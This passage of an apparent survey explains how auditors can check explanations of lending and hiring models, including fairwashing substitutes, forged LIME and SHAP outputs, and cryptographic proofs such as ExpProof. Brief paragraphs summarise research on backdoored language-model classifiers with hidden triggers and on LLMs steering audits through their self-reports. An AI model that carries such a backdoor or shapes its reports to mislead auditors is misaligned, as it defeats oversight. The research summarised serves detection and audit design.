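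They accept that explanations can be useful and checkable for tables with few inputs, especially those from Anchors, a method that looks for the widest range of cases that nearly always get the same decision. Suppose a model uses four unrelated inputs, each with three equally common bands, such as low, middle and high income. A rule that fixes the bands of two inputs covers a ninth of applicants, so 1,260 records are enough to test it. Even a rule that fixes all four needs about 11,000 records, which many lenders have.

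The same arithmetic applies to larger models. A rule that restricts two such inputs covers a ninth of applicants even if the model uses 300 inputs, so the number of inputs in the rule matters more than the number in the model. But a complicated model may not follow any short rule closely.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly exact limits on the amount of data needed for rules like those of Anchors, where everyone in the region should get the same decision. The amount depends roughly on how many cases can lie outside one another's regions while each region still contains both approvals and refusals, a number that is large when there are many small, separate regions. The paper also proves that estimating the average decision in each region can be impossible even for someone who knows the model completely, because the average depends on how common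 different kinds of people are. An auditor with full access to a lender's model would therefore still need good data on its applicants.

An auditor that can query the model can invent applicants inside the stated region instead of waiting for real ones. But the invented applicants have to be realistic, for the same reason that LIME's and SHAP's artificial cases do, and the developer must not recognise them as test cases.

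A true explanation can pass all of these tests and still mislead. In the refused-loan example from Hinns and colleagues, a query would confirm the counterfactual that leaves out sex but would not reveal the one the lender withheld.

### How much work true explanations save

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) examines how explanations help an auditor if the developer always tells the truth. The auditor tests whether changing one input, such as sex, can ever change a decision. Without explanations, the auditor sends the model random pairs of applicants who differ only in sex. If 1 percent of such pairs get different decisions, testing about 460 pairs gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

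For a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and approves anyone above a cutoff, one true counterfactual is enough. The shortest route from refusal to approval changes each input in proportion to its weight. If the weights are 3 for income, 4 for savings and 0 for sex, the nearest approved case differs in income and savings in the ratio 3 to 4 and has the same sex. Any difference in sex would prove that the model uses it. (The proof treats every input as a number that can take any value.)

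For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the list of questions that led to the decision. The auditor changes one answer at a time to explore other branches until it meets a question about sex. In the worst case this takes about as many queries as the tree has nodes, but Yadav and colleagues found that it usually takes far fewer. These are averages over 1,000 runs on trees up to 15 questions deep:

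| Data | Input tested | Nodes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | Wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

Anchors help less reliably. For a linear model, a true anchor may cover only cases that the auditor could already have classified from the original answer, in which case it doesn't reduce the number of queries needed. With more typical anchors, the auditor needed less than half as many queries on the income data.

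The auditor can rely on so few queries only if the lender answers honestly. A lender whose linear model uses sex could answer the single query with a case that differs only in income, and the auditor would clear the model at once. If the lender also makes its decisions with another model, Yadav and colleagues see no way for the auditor to notice. They suggest that a trusted third party hold the real model and answer the queries.

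If the decisions are real and only the explanations are false, the auditor can check the explanations, but checking them takes more cases than using them saves. The standard bound that Yadav and colleagues use requires about 26,500 cases from an anchor's region to measure its accuracy to within 1 percentage point with 99 percent confidence. Random testing for a 1 percent effect takes 460 pairs. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who thinks the developer is likely to lie should test pairs without using anchors.

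### Substitute models that hide a gap

Instead of explaining decisions one at a time, a developer can file a simple substitute model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the real one. The obvious check is fidelity, the share of cases in which the two models agree. Suppose the real model approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and the lender files a substitute that approves 53 of each:

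| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the real model | 60 | 45 |
| Approved by the substitute | 53 | 53 |
| Approvals that became refusals | 7 | 0 |
| Refusals that became approvals | 0 | 8 |

The models agree in 185 of 200 cases, or 92.5 percent, yet the gap of 15 percentage points has disappeared, so high fidelity is poor evidence of honesty. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2021) found that such substitutes can also keep high fidelity for people whose data the developer didn't use to build them.

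In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) compare the substitute's mistakes in each group. In the example, its only mistakes are refusing 12 percent of the men whom the real model approved and approving 15 percent of the women whom the real model refused. A substitute built honestly would make similar mistakes for both groups. Their detector, FRAUD-Detect, measures how much the mistakes differ between the groups and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

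They also prove that some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose a substitute approves a share $T$ of the people whom the real model approves and a share $F$ of those whom it refuses, with the same shares for men and women. The substitute's gap in approval rates is then the real gap multiplied by $T-F$. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, a gap of 15 points shrinks to 12, even if the lender is honest and the error rates are the same for both groups. A dishonest lender could exploit this by filing a cruder substitute. With shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the gap shrinks to 7.5 points and the detector still finds no difference between the groups. An auditor would therefore also need to require a minimum fidelity.

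Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the detector on COMPAS, income and bank-marketing data. Its score generally rose as they made substitutes hide more of the gap. For one type of model on COMPAS, halving the displayed gap quadrupled the score. They then tested a developer who knew about the detector and designed the substitute to score below its threshold. For a COMPAS model with a real gap of 21 points, a threshold of 0.2 let through a substitute that showed no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap the developer could show was 11 points, so the detector limited the deception but still let the developer hide about half of the gap. The scores also vary with the dataset and the type of model, so auditors have no universal threshold to apply.

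FRAUD-Detect needs the real model's decisions and each person's sex or race. An auditor with that data can calculate the difference (60 − 45 = 15) without looking at the substitute.

### Why not test the decisions directly?

Bordt and colleagues make this a general objection. An examiner must be able to query the model to check whether an explanation has anything to do with it at all. But an examiner with that access can also measure approval rates, or any other sign of discrimination, on cases it chooses, so it doesn't need an explanation written by someone with an interest in hiding the problem. Even with the source code and training data, the examiner couldn't verify the explanation, because a complicated model has no single correct explanation to compare it with. Bordt and colleagues claim only that explanations add nothing once an examiner can query the model, not that queries can settle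 every legal question.

Much of the evidence supports auditing decisions directly. An auditor needs only the decisions to search for incoherent pairs or to run the random tests that Yadav and colleagues recommend against a dishonest developer. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model treats men and women differently should start with the decisions.

Under some laws, the explanation itself has to be checked. An American lender must give refused applicants accurate reasons, and an auditor can't tell whether it does so by measuring approval rates. A false reason can also be stronger evidence of discrimination than a gap in approval rates. Men and women may be approved at different rates because their incomes differ, but if a lender tells a woman it refused her for low income and then approves a man with the same finances, the reason it gave her can't be right. Such evidence matters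 more if, as the CFPB now holds, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't prohibit lending practices just because their effects are unequal.

An auditor can also use explanations to decide what to test, provided that it believes only the damaging ones. If a decision tree's explanation mentions sex, the auditor can confirm this with a few pairs. If 50 explanations don't mention it, the auditor can ignore them and go on to random testing. Checking the explanations first adds at most 50 queries and may save hundreds.

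Some recent evidence suggests that a model's explanations can unintentionally reveal tampering. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) examines language models that classify texts and explain their answers, but which an attacker has trained to answer wrongly whenever a hidden trigger appears. The attack often changed the answer without producing an explanation that fitted the text, so the explanation from a single query could raise suspicion when the answer alone could not. This signal was weaker when the attacker also disguised the explanations, as a dishonest developer presumably would.

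If an auditor lets explanations guide all of its tests, the developer can steer them. For example, if the auditor tests only the inputs that a lender calls important, the lender can leave sex off the list. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies this problem as a game in which a language model reports how much each part of its input mattered, and the report can affect what the auditor checks. A simple precaution is to choose some tests at random, regardless of the explanation.

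The reply to Bordt and colleagues also works only if decisions could contradict the explanations. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove that many explanations don't meet this standard. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the models an auditor thinks possible to a less complex set than the prediction alone does. If the model could be a decision tree of any size, even a true SHAP explanation isn't informative. Counterfactual explanations aren't informative either if the model could be any smooth function.

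Both become informative if the developer also vouches for a property of the model, such as a limit on the depth of the tree or on how fast the score can change. The developer can instead state that the explanation holds for everyone within a certain distance of the applicant. An auditor can test that statement on other people within that distance, but will again have trouble finding any if the distance is very small.

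## Which explanation should an auditor demand?

An explanation short enough for an auditor to check leaves out most of what a complicated model does. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) conclude in *Unpacking the Black Box* that a regulator should therefore demand a targeted explanation, which shows the behaviour on which regulator and developer disagree, even if it describes the rest of the model badly.

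### What the developer keeps

They treat regulation as a game with two moves. The regulator first picks a few inputs and states how the model's scores must vary with them. An explanation here is a linear regression of the scores on those inputs, and the regulator fixes its coefficients. The developer then chooses the model it likes best among all those with the required explanation. It wants the most accurate predictions, while the regulator also wants something else, such as a smaller difference between groups. Blattner and colleagues prove that the developer will choose

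$$\hat f(x)=x_S'\beta^P+r^A(x).$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the inputs in the explanation and $\beta^P$ for the coefficients that the regulator set. The last term, $r^A(x)$, is the part of the developer's favourite model that a regression on those inputs does not capture. The developer uses the regulator's coefficients for the explained part and leaves the rest of its favourite model unchanged.

In their simplest example, a company plays the regulator's role and a hiring manager plays the developer's. The manager's software scores applicants on whether they have a degree and whether their résumé shows a career break. Suppose half of the applicants have a degree, 30 percent have had a break, and the two are unrelated. The most accurate score is 50 points, plus 20 for a degree and minus 10 for a break. Breaks are more common among women (40 percent) than men (20 percent), so women score 2 points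 lower on average. The company would give up some accuracy to reduce this difference, and wants a break to lower the score by only 4 points.

An explanation that groups applicants by degree shows an average score of 67 for those with a degree and 47 for those without. The company agrees with the manager about degrees, so it doesn't object. The manager keeps deducting 10 points for a career break, and women still score 2 points lower than men. An explanation that groups applicants by career break shows an average of 60 for those without a break and 50 for those with one. The company can then require the manager to cut this difference to 4 points, which reduces women's disadvantage to 0.8 points.

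A developer may also rearrange its scores so that the explanation doesn't reveal a distortion. In a lending example from the 2021 version of the paper, Blattner and colleagues consider a lender that profits from heavy borrowers, who use most of their credit limit, and so wants to give them higher scores than their risk justifies. The regulator asks for the average scores of applicants with and without a past default. Suppose heavy borrowers are 30 percent of each group and the lender wants to give them 10 extra points. This would raise both averages by 3, and the regulator would object. The lender therefore adds 7 points for heavy borrowers and takes 3 from everyone else. Both averages are now correct, but heavy borrowers still have a 10-point advantage, and other applicants' scores are 3 points too low.

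### When a ban on complex models works better

The regulator could instead forbid any model it can't read in full. In the hiring example, the company could let the software count only degrees. The table gives the company's loss as the average squared difference between the actual scores and the scores the company would have chosen.

| Rule | Points deducted for a break | Loss if the company wants 4 | Loss if the company wants 7 |
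|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, explained by degree | 10 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| Simple model that counts only degrees | 0 | 3.4 | 10.3 |
| Any model, explained by career break | 4 or 7 | 0 | 0 |

If the company wants a deduction of less than 5 points, ignoring breaks altogether is closer to its wishes than the manager's 10, so the ban beats an explanation by degree. Above 5 points, the explanation is better. Blattner and colleagues prove the general rule. If $f$ is the developer's ideal model and $f^P$ the regulator's, requiring an explanation in terms of inputs $S_1$ beats allowing only linear models of inputs $S_2$ exactly when

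$$\min_\beta \mathrm{E}\bigl[(f-f^P-x_{S_1}'\beta)^2\bigr]<\min_\beta \mathrm{E}\bigl[(f^P-x_{S_2}'\beta)^2\bigr].$$

The left side is the part of the disagreement that the explanation misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model can't reproduce. A lender and its regulator agree about most of what makes a borrower risky, so the left side will often be smaller. A ban makes sense if the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or if a simple model loses little accuracy.

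A ban can even create a disagreement. Suppose a hospital buys software that a vendor fitted to a different mix of patients. If both want the correct risk for every kind of patient, a flexible model can satisfy both, whatever the mix. But a model that may use only blood pressure has to average over patients with and without heart conditions, and the right average depends on how many of each there are. (This assumes plentiful data. With few records of some kinds of patient, even a flexible model has to favour one group over another.)

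### Aiming at the disagreement

An explanation by degree summarises the manager's software better, since degrees account for 83 percent of the variation in its scores. Blattner and colleagues point out that many explanation tools are designed for this kind of fidelity to average behaviour. That is the wrong goal for the company, because everything the company objects to is in the remaining 17 percent.

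The best explanation provably uses the inputs that best summarise the difference between the two parties' ideal models. If the regulator is worried about a difference between groups, these are the inputs that best predict which group a person belongs to. This works even if the developer's model doesn't use sex or race as an input.

In the 2024 version, Blattner and colleagues add that if the regulator can observe group membership, the best explanation focuses on membership itself. That explanation is simply the difference in average scores between the groups, which is close to the demographic parity gap. This is nearly the direct test of decisions that Bordt and colleagues prefer. Focusing on other inputs is useful mainly when the auditor doesn't know each applicant's group, but the auditor still needs some group data to find out which inputs predict membership.

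### The test on credit records

Blattner and colleagues tried this on about 300,000 American credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models on 80 percent of the files to predict repayment over two years from 518 features, and tested them on the rest. The files did not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses, and classified about 20 percent of people as members of a minority group. The complex model was a set of boosted trees, which are many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Applicants needed a predicted repayment chance of at least 85 percent to be approved.

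The general explanation used the five inputs that best predicted repayment, and the targeted one used the five that best predicted minority status. The simple models were linear regressions, also on five inputs. The last column below shows the share of variation in repayment that each model predicted, calculated from the researchers' error figures.

| Model | Approval gap (points) | Gap in average score (points) | Variation predicted |
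|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no rule | 4.55 | 10.1 | 28% |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.87 | 4.6 | 21% |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.04 | 4.0 | 21% |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 6.2 | 15% |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 3.5 | 12% |

Without a rule, the lender approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often. The general explanation cut this gap to 0.9 points and the targeted one to almost zero. Both complex models still predicted repayment better than the simple ones. Blattner and colleagues write in their introduction that a simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point, but their results table shows the gap falling *to* 1.0 point, a reduction of about 3.5 points. Simple models therefore did much better on fairness than the introduction suggests, and their main weakness was poor prediction.

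The two explanations shared only two of their five inputs. The general one included the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted one included the person's average card limit and whether they had recently been paying off their cards in full, which reflect access to credit as well as risk. In the lender's preferred model, a card limit one standard deviation higher went with a predicted default rate 4 points lower, if the other four inputs stayed the same. Under the targeted explanation, the same increase had to go with a rate 0.8 points higher.

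The near-zero gap applies only at the 85 percent cutoff. Average scores still differed by 4.0 points, slightly more than in the regulator's simple model, so a lender with another cutoff could have a larger approval gap. By a rough calculation, chance alone could move each approval gap by about 0.7 points in a test of 60,000 people. The large improvement over having no rule is well supported, but the advantage of the targeted explanation over the general one is less certain.

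Targeting mattered even less in a second test, where the regulator wanted scores that would predict well in a recession. The researchers assumed that 50,000 people whom card issuers had recently refused would all default in a bad economy and all repay in a good one. The error in the bad economy was 0.178 without a rule and 0.156 with either the general or the targeted explanation. Past credit problems helped to predict both ordinary defaults and who would default in a recession, so the two explanations gave similar information. An auditor gains most from targeting when its concern has little to do with what drives the scores overall.

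### What the regulator has to know

The theory assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does. In the credit study, the required coefficients came from the regulator's ideal model, which was built from the same 518 features. A regulator that could build this model could simply tell the lender to use it. Real regulators would have to set cruder targets, such as a maximum difference in average scores, and the study doesn't measure how well these would work.

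The regulator must also know where its interests and the lender's diverge. Blattner and colleagues get a perfect result only if the explanation has at least as many numbers as there are separate points of disagreement. Suppose the regulator asks for the average scores of heavy borrowers and of everyone else. If half of the heavy borrowers have a past default, a lender that wants to favour that half can add 10 points to their scores and subtract 10 from the other half's without changing either average.

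A regulator that targets the wrong subject has the same problem as the company that asked about degrees. The danger is greater when the developer wants to discriminate. The lender in the credit study only wanted accuracy, and its approval gap was a side effect. A lender that profits from excluding a group could read the regulator's list of five inputs and look for a sixth that it could use to exclude the same group. The regulator could withhold some questions until the lender has chosen its model. But questions that the lender doesn't know about can't guide that choice, so the regulator also needs to announce some in advance.

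The theory also assumes that the lender cares about the accuracy of every score. If it cares only about approvals, it can meet a requirement based on an explanation of scores without changing any decisions. Suppose the regulator requires the average score of minority applicants to rise by 4 points, and a fifth of them have scores of 40. The lender can comply by raising those scores to 60, still far below the approval cutoff of 85. The auditor should therefore ask for an explanation of approvals. Blattner and colleagues expect their results to carry over to yes-or-no decisions but don't prove it.

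Finally, the lender must compute the explanation honestly. If it can invent the coefficients, it will keep the model it prefers and the approval gap will stay at 4.5 points. A dishonest lender can learn from a targeted request exactly which numbers to forge, but those numbers are also fairly easy to check. They come from a regression on real applicants, so the lender can't manipulate them through impossible cases as it can with LIME and SHAP. The auditor also doesn't have to find people in a tiny region. With records of 10,000 applicants, a fifth of them from minorities, the auditor could measure the approval gap to within about 2 points. It would still have to confirm that the records were complete and that the scores came from the model in use.

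Waiting for real outcomes would avoid the need for an explanation, but a large approval gap in a given year may be due to an unusual set of applicants rather than the model. Blattner and colleagues argue that if the regulator punishes every large gap, honest lenders will protect themselves with overcautious models, for example by refusing all risky applicants. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, favour checking a model after training but before use, so that the regulator can judge the lender's choices separately from its luck and act before the model harms anyone. They acknowledge that such checks can cost more than counting outcomes. The checks also add less when future applicants closely resemble those in the training data, because luck then matters less.

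### A stricter pass mark when developers can cheat

If the auditor can't rule out forgery, it can make the test harder to pass. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, studied tests whose inputs the examined party can secretly falsify, at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. One of their examples is a carmaker that fits its vehicles with devices that lower emissions during testing. They found that the examiner should set the pass mark above the true standard.

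Suppose the law allows an approval gap of up to 10 points, approval is worth €1 million to a developer, and each point by which it makes the gap look smaller costs €200,000. A developer will then hide up to 5 points. If the auditor passes every model that shows a gap of 10 points or less, models with true gaps of up to 15 will pass. The auditor should pass only those that show 5 or less:

| True gap | Cost of showing 10 | Cost of showing 5 | Passes at 5? |
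|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 8 | 0 | €600,000 | yes |
| 10 | 0 | €1 million | just |
| 12 | €400,000 | €1.4 million | no |
| 15 | €1 million | €2 million | no |

Every lawful model passes and every unlawful one fails, but only because the developers with true gaps between 5 and 10 also cheat. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and prove that the best test has to induce it. In one of their examples, lawful developers can lose more than half of what approval would have been worth to them under a test that nobody could falsify.

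A regulator could hardly adopt a rule that relies on lawful firms to doctor their figures. Firms that refuse to cheat will fail the stricter pass mark unless they can reduce their real gaps at a reasonable cost. The example supports a margin of safety, but the auditor has to weigh that margin against the lawful models it would exclude.

When cheating is cheaper, no pass mark separates lawful models from unlawful ones. At €80,000 a point, a developer with a true gap of 12 can afford to show zero, and the auditor can't ask for less than zero. The best test then gives some unlawful models a chance of approval if their developers report honestly. A developer with a gap of 11 would spend €880,000 to show zero and keep €120,000. If the test approves 12 percent of the models that show a gap of 11, the developer does equally well by telling the truth. If cheating costs even less, the test must also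 refuse some lawful models at random, and if cheating is free, the test gives the auditor no information. A regulator would find random approvals and refusals hard to defend, so making cheating more expensive is more promising than refining the pass mark.

The auditor can do better if it can detect how much a developer falsifies, even if it can't tell which models are affected. Suppose one supplier submits all 100 models from the earlier audit, of which 30 comply. The auditor again approves any group in which at least half the models comply, and cheating is free. With a pass-or-fail test, the supplier doctors 30 of the 70 noncompliant models, and the auditor approves 60, as many as with the lax test in Bayesian persuasion.

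Perez-Richet and Skreta show that a third grade helps. With these numbers, their test gives a clear pass to 20 compliant models, a borderline grade to 10 compliant and 10 bad ones, and a fail to the other 60 bad ones. Half of the borderline models comply, so the auditor approves the whole group, bringing total approvals to 40. If the supplier doctors any bad models, the compliant share of the borderline group is likely to drop below half, and the auditor refuses the whole group. Doctoring 30 models would then leave only the clear passes, 20 compliant and 20 doctored, for the same total of 40 approvals. The supplier gains nothing by cheating, and the auditor makes 90 correct decisions instead of 70. An auditor with some ability to detect manipulation should therefore ask for graded results and approve borderline models only if it finds no manipulation.

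### The case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. The evidence on forged explanations strengthens this argument. If a credit model is a short table of points, the auditor can see from the table how it treats every applicant. The lender doesn't choose reference data or provide a separate explanation that it could falsify, but the auditor must still verify that the lender uses the model it filed.

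Blattner and colleagues reply that readable models lose too much accuracy, because their five-input models predicted 12 to 15 percent of the variation in repayment while the complex model predicted 28 percent. They report the same pattern with ten or twenty inputs. Worse predictions can lead lenders to refuse people who would have repaid.

But a linear regression on a handful of inputs doesn't represent readable models well. In the researchers' comparison of methods, a linear model that apparently used all 518 features predicted 26 percent of the variation, almost as much as the boosted trees. A commercial credit score used alone predicted 21 percent, as much as the complex model did under either explanation. An auditor couldn't take in 518 coefficients at a glance, but could use them to calculate exactly how each feature affects any score. The regulator could also impose a targeted explanation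 on such a model, because the researchers' method of meeting the required coefficients would keep it linear. The study didn't test this combination, or other readable designs such as scorecards and short decision trees.

The choice also depends on how often lenders explain their models honestly. In the credit study, an honest targeted explanation leaves an approval gap of 0.04 points, a forged one leaves 4.55, and the regulator's simple model leaves 1.00. If the regulator cares only about the average gap, it should allow complex models only if at least 79 percent of lenders explain them honestly. It could accept a lower share if it also values better predictions. If it can't verify explanations at all, the argument for allowing complex models is much weaker, because the theorem supporting it assumes the explanation is true.

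## Can a developer prove that an explanation was computed correctly?

A lender can prove that it ran LIME properly on the model behind a decision without revealing the model. To do this, it needs a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the hidden model, and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation used that model. Together they rule out several ways of faking an explanation, but they don't make LIME's explanations any more faithful to the model.

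### Fixing a model that nobody else can see

A cryptographic commitment is a short code that the lender calculates from its model and publishes. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, write it as

$$\mathrm{com}=\mathrm{Commit}(m;\rho),$$

where $m$ is the model and $\rho$ is a random number that the lender keeps secret. The code is binding, which means that the lender cannot feasibly find a second model with the same code. If it changes a single weight, its model no longer matches what it published. The code is also hiding, so it reveals nothing about the model. Without the random number, a competitor could guess a simple model, calculate its code and see whether the two matched.

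A commitment alone doesn't show that the lender uses the model. The lender could open the commitment by handing over the model and the random number, but then the model would no longer be secret.

### Proving a calculation without showing it

Suppose a model adds up weighted inputs, and an applicant who earns €40,000 and owes €10,000 scores 50. The lender claims to know two weights for which $40w_1+10w_2=50$, and that these are the weights behind its published code. It can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the applicant that both claims are true. An honest lender can always produce a valid proof, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of convincing the applicant of a false claim. The proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claims, although the score reveals a little about them.

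Such proofs rely on random checks. The software turns the calculation into a claim that two long polynomials are equal, then compares them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the software draws the point from two billion possibilities, a false claim passes at most one time in two million, and further checks make this chance far smaller. The checks take much less work than the original calculation, so a proof can be quick to verify even when it is slow to produce.

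### ExpProof, from commitment to proof

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines these tools to prove that LIME explanations were computed correctly. Before anyone applies for a loan, the lender publishes one commitment to its model's weights and another to a secret random number. The model's architecture (such as its number of layers) is public, and so are LIME's settings, though the lender may commit to some of those settings instead of publishing them.

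An applicant then sends their details with a random number of their own. The software adds this to the lender's committed number to get the key that determines LIME's altered copies. If the numbers run from 0 to 99, for example, a lender's 37 and an applicant's 85 add up to 122, which wraps round to 22. Neither side can steer the result, because the lender fixed its number first and the applicant couldn't see it. This stops the lender from rerunning LIME with new keys until it gets a chart it likes.

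Next the model scores the applicant and every altered copy, and LIME fits its linear model to the scores. The lender sends the decision, the explanation, and a proof that the copies came from the shared key, that the committed model produced all the scores, and that the coefficients solve the fitting problem under the agreed settings. The applicant checks the proof without seeing the model's weights.

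A lender that disliked an explanation could still claim a technical fault and ask for a new random number, so the rules would have to count a missing answer as a failed check.

### Checking a solution instead of finding it

Every step inside a zero-knowledge proof takes a lot of computation, and solving LIME's fitting problem takes many steps. But checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. For example, finding a square root takes several rounds of approximation, while checking it takes one multiplication.

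ExpProof fits the linear model with LASSO, a method that adds a penalty for large coefficients so that minor ones drop to zero. In the smallest possible case, with one altered copy, an input of 1, an answer of 3 and a penalty weight of 1, the task is to find the coefficient $w$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12(w-3)^2+|w| .$$

The lender claims that the coefficient is 2, which gives a total of 2.5. To prove that no other coefficient gives a lower total, it uses a companion formula called the dual, $-\tfrac12v^2-3v$. For any $v$ between −1 and 1, the dual is never above the true minimum. The lender supplies $v=-1$, which gives 2.5. The minimum therefore can't be lower than 2.5, and the lender's coefficient reaches that total, so the coefficient is correct. If the lender had claimed 0 to hide the input, its total would have been 4.5, and the proof would have failed because no permitted $v$ brings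 the dual above 2.5.

The difference between the two values is the duality gap. Proof software works with whole numbers, so rounding usually leaves a small gap, and ExpProof accepts any gap below a public tolerance. In the example, a tolerance of 0.005 would let the lender claim any coefficient from 1.9 to 2.1. An auditor, not the lender, should therefore set the tolerance and keep it small.

### What the proofs cost

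Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard datasets: Adult (census records with 14 inputs), German Credit (20 inputs) and a set of credit-card defaults (23 inputs). Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units, or roughly 500 to 700 weights, and their random forests had five or six trees. For neural networks with standard LIME, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify, and was at most 13 KB.

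Forests cost more, and so did a variant called BorderLIME. For an applicant far from the cutoff, all the altered copies may get the same decision, which leaves LIME with nothing to explain. BorderLIME first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model there. These are the average costs with one way of drawing the copies:

| Model and method | Time to generate | Time to verify | Size |
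|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

A lender that used a small neural network to assess 10,000 applications a day would need about eight such servers running around the clock to prove a LIME explanation for each one. A bank could afford that, but real credit models are larger. The model that Ribeiro and colleagues explained on a laptop had 1,000 trees rather than six.

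The proofs had little effect on quality. Rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places lowered their accuracy by about 1 percent. The researchers also compared four versions of standard LIME, which differed in how they drew the copies and whether they weighted them by distance. They found no large difference in how well the explanations matched the model's behaviour nearby. They favour bell-curve (Gaussian) sampling without distance weights, because it gives faithful explanations and takes little computation to prove. That version has no width setting for a lender to manipulate, though the spread of the copies has much the same effect.

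The number of copies mattered more. The timed proofs used 300 copies for each explanation, but the explanations matched the models better with 5,000.

### Which kinds of cheating remain

A valid proof excludes some kinds of cheating completely and leaves others untouched:

| What the lender might do | Excluded? |
|---|---|
| Explain a harmless model instead of the one that gave the score | Yes |
| Use different models for different applicants | Yes, if all of them check against the same commitment |
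| Change the model after the audit | Yes, unless the auditor accepts a new commitment |
| Change LIME's settings for one applicant | Yes |
| Invent or alter coefficients | Yes, beyond the tolerance |
| Pick a flattering model or settings before committing | No |
| Train the model to behave innocently on artificial cases | No |
| Decide the loan in some other way than by the proved score | No |

The commitment records what the lender settled on but not what it tried beforehand, so it has the same weakness as registering a method after the model is finished.

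ExpProof can also give a valid proof for a misleading explanation, because a model can still treat LIME's artificial cases differently from real people. The architecture is public, so an auditor might notice a separate component for detecting artificial cases, but a network can learn the same behaviour in its weights. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can train a model to make biased decisions and produce innocuous explanations.

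Finally, each proof covers one calculation. If the lender gives proofs only to the auditor, it can use another model for everyone else. Even if every applicant gets a proof, it shows only that the committed model gives a certain score for certain inputs. It doesn't show that those inputs were true or that the lender followed the score, which a loan officer could overrule.

The rounding creates a similar problem. The proof applies to the rounded model, so the lender must also make its real decisions with that version.

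### Would a proof of training help?

Yadav and colleagues suggest that a proof of training could stop developers from building models that fool LIME. ZKAudit, the system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), offers such a proof. The developer publishes codes for its training data and final weights, then proves that honest training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then request a further calculation on the hidden data and model, along with a proof that the result is correct.

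But ZKAudit doesn't prevent the developer from manipulating the data. Luck and colleagues consider a developer that knows the audit data in advance and forges its training data to match. Even if the developer then trains the model honestly, the model passes the audit and fails elsewhere. In one attack, the model could pass an audit that required 99 percent accuracy but was right less than 30 percent of the time on new cases from the same population. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data didn't reveal the forgery.

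Six of the nine certification schemes that Luck and colleagues reviewed were at least partly vulnerable to this kind of attack. The cryptography worked in every case, but the schemes proved a property of the model on one dataset, and the developer could prepare for that dataset. They propose that the developer commit to its model first and the auditor then draw fresh data.

Training proofs are also slow to produce. In a comparison, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ZKAudit takes 328 seconds to prove each training step of an image model with 3.5 million weights. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take almost four days.

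### Proving fairness instead

A developer can prove a property of the model's decisions, such as fairness, without relying on an explanation. *FairZK* (2025) describes a system that measures fairness from the model's weights and aggregate information about the inputs. It doesn't use a specific dataset, so the developer has no audit cases to prepare for. The system took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million weights.

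*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) presents OATH, which also covers the period after the audit. The lender first adjusts its model to satisfy a fairness measure and proves that the committed model meets it. OATH then guarantees that even a dishonest lender uses this model for the "vast majority" of client queries, which a one-off audit can't do. The remaining queries matter if the group at risk is small, because a lender could treat 1 percent of applicants differently and still use the certified model for the vast majority.

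An auditor concerned about unequal approval rates would learn more from these proofs than from ExpProof for the same amount of computation. Ten LIME explanations, at 300 copies each, require about 3,000 predictions on artificial people. If the lender instead proved 3,000 decisions about real applicants, half of them women, the auditor could measure the demographic parity gap to within about 3.5 percentage points. The auditor would need reliable records of who the applicants were, but wouldn't have to trust LIME. Proofs of explanations are more useful where the law entitles each applicant to an accurate reason.

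An auditor with a right to the model file doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof, because it can check the file against the published commitment and run any test it likes. The proofs are for auditors without that right and for applicants, who will rarely have it.

### Trusting a chip instead of a proof

Secure hardware offers a less computationally intensive way to show which program ran. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that runs a program and produces a signed statement identifying that program. A lender could run its model and LIME in this environment and send the statement with each explanation.

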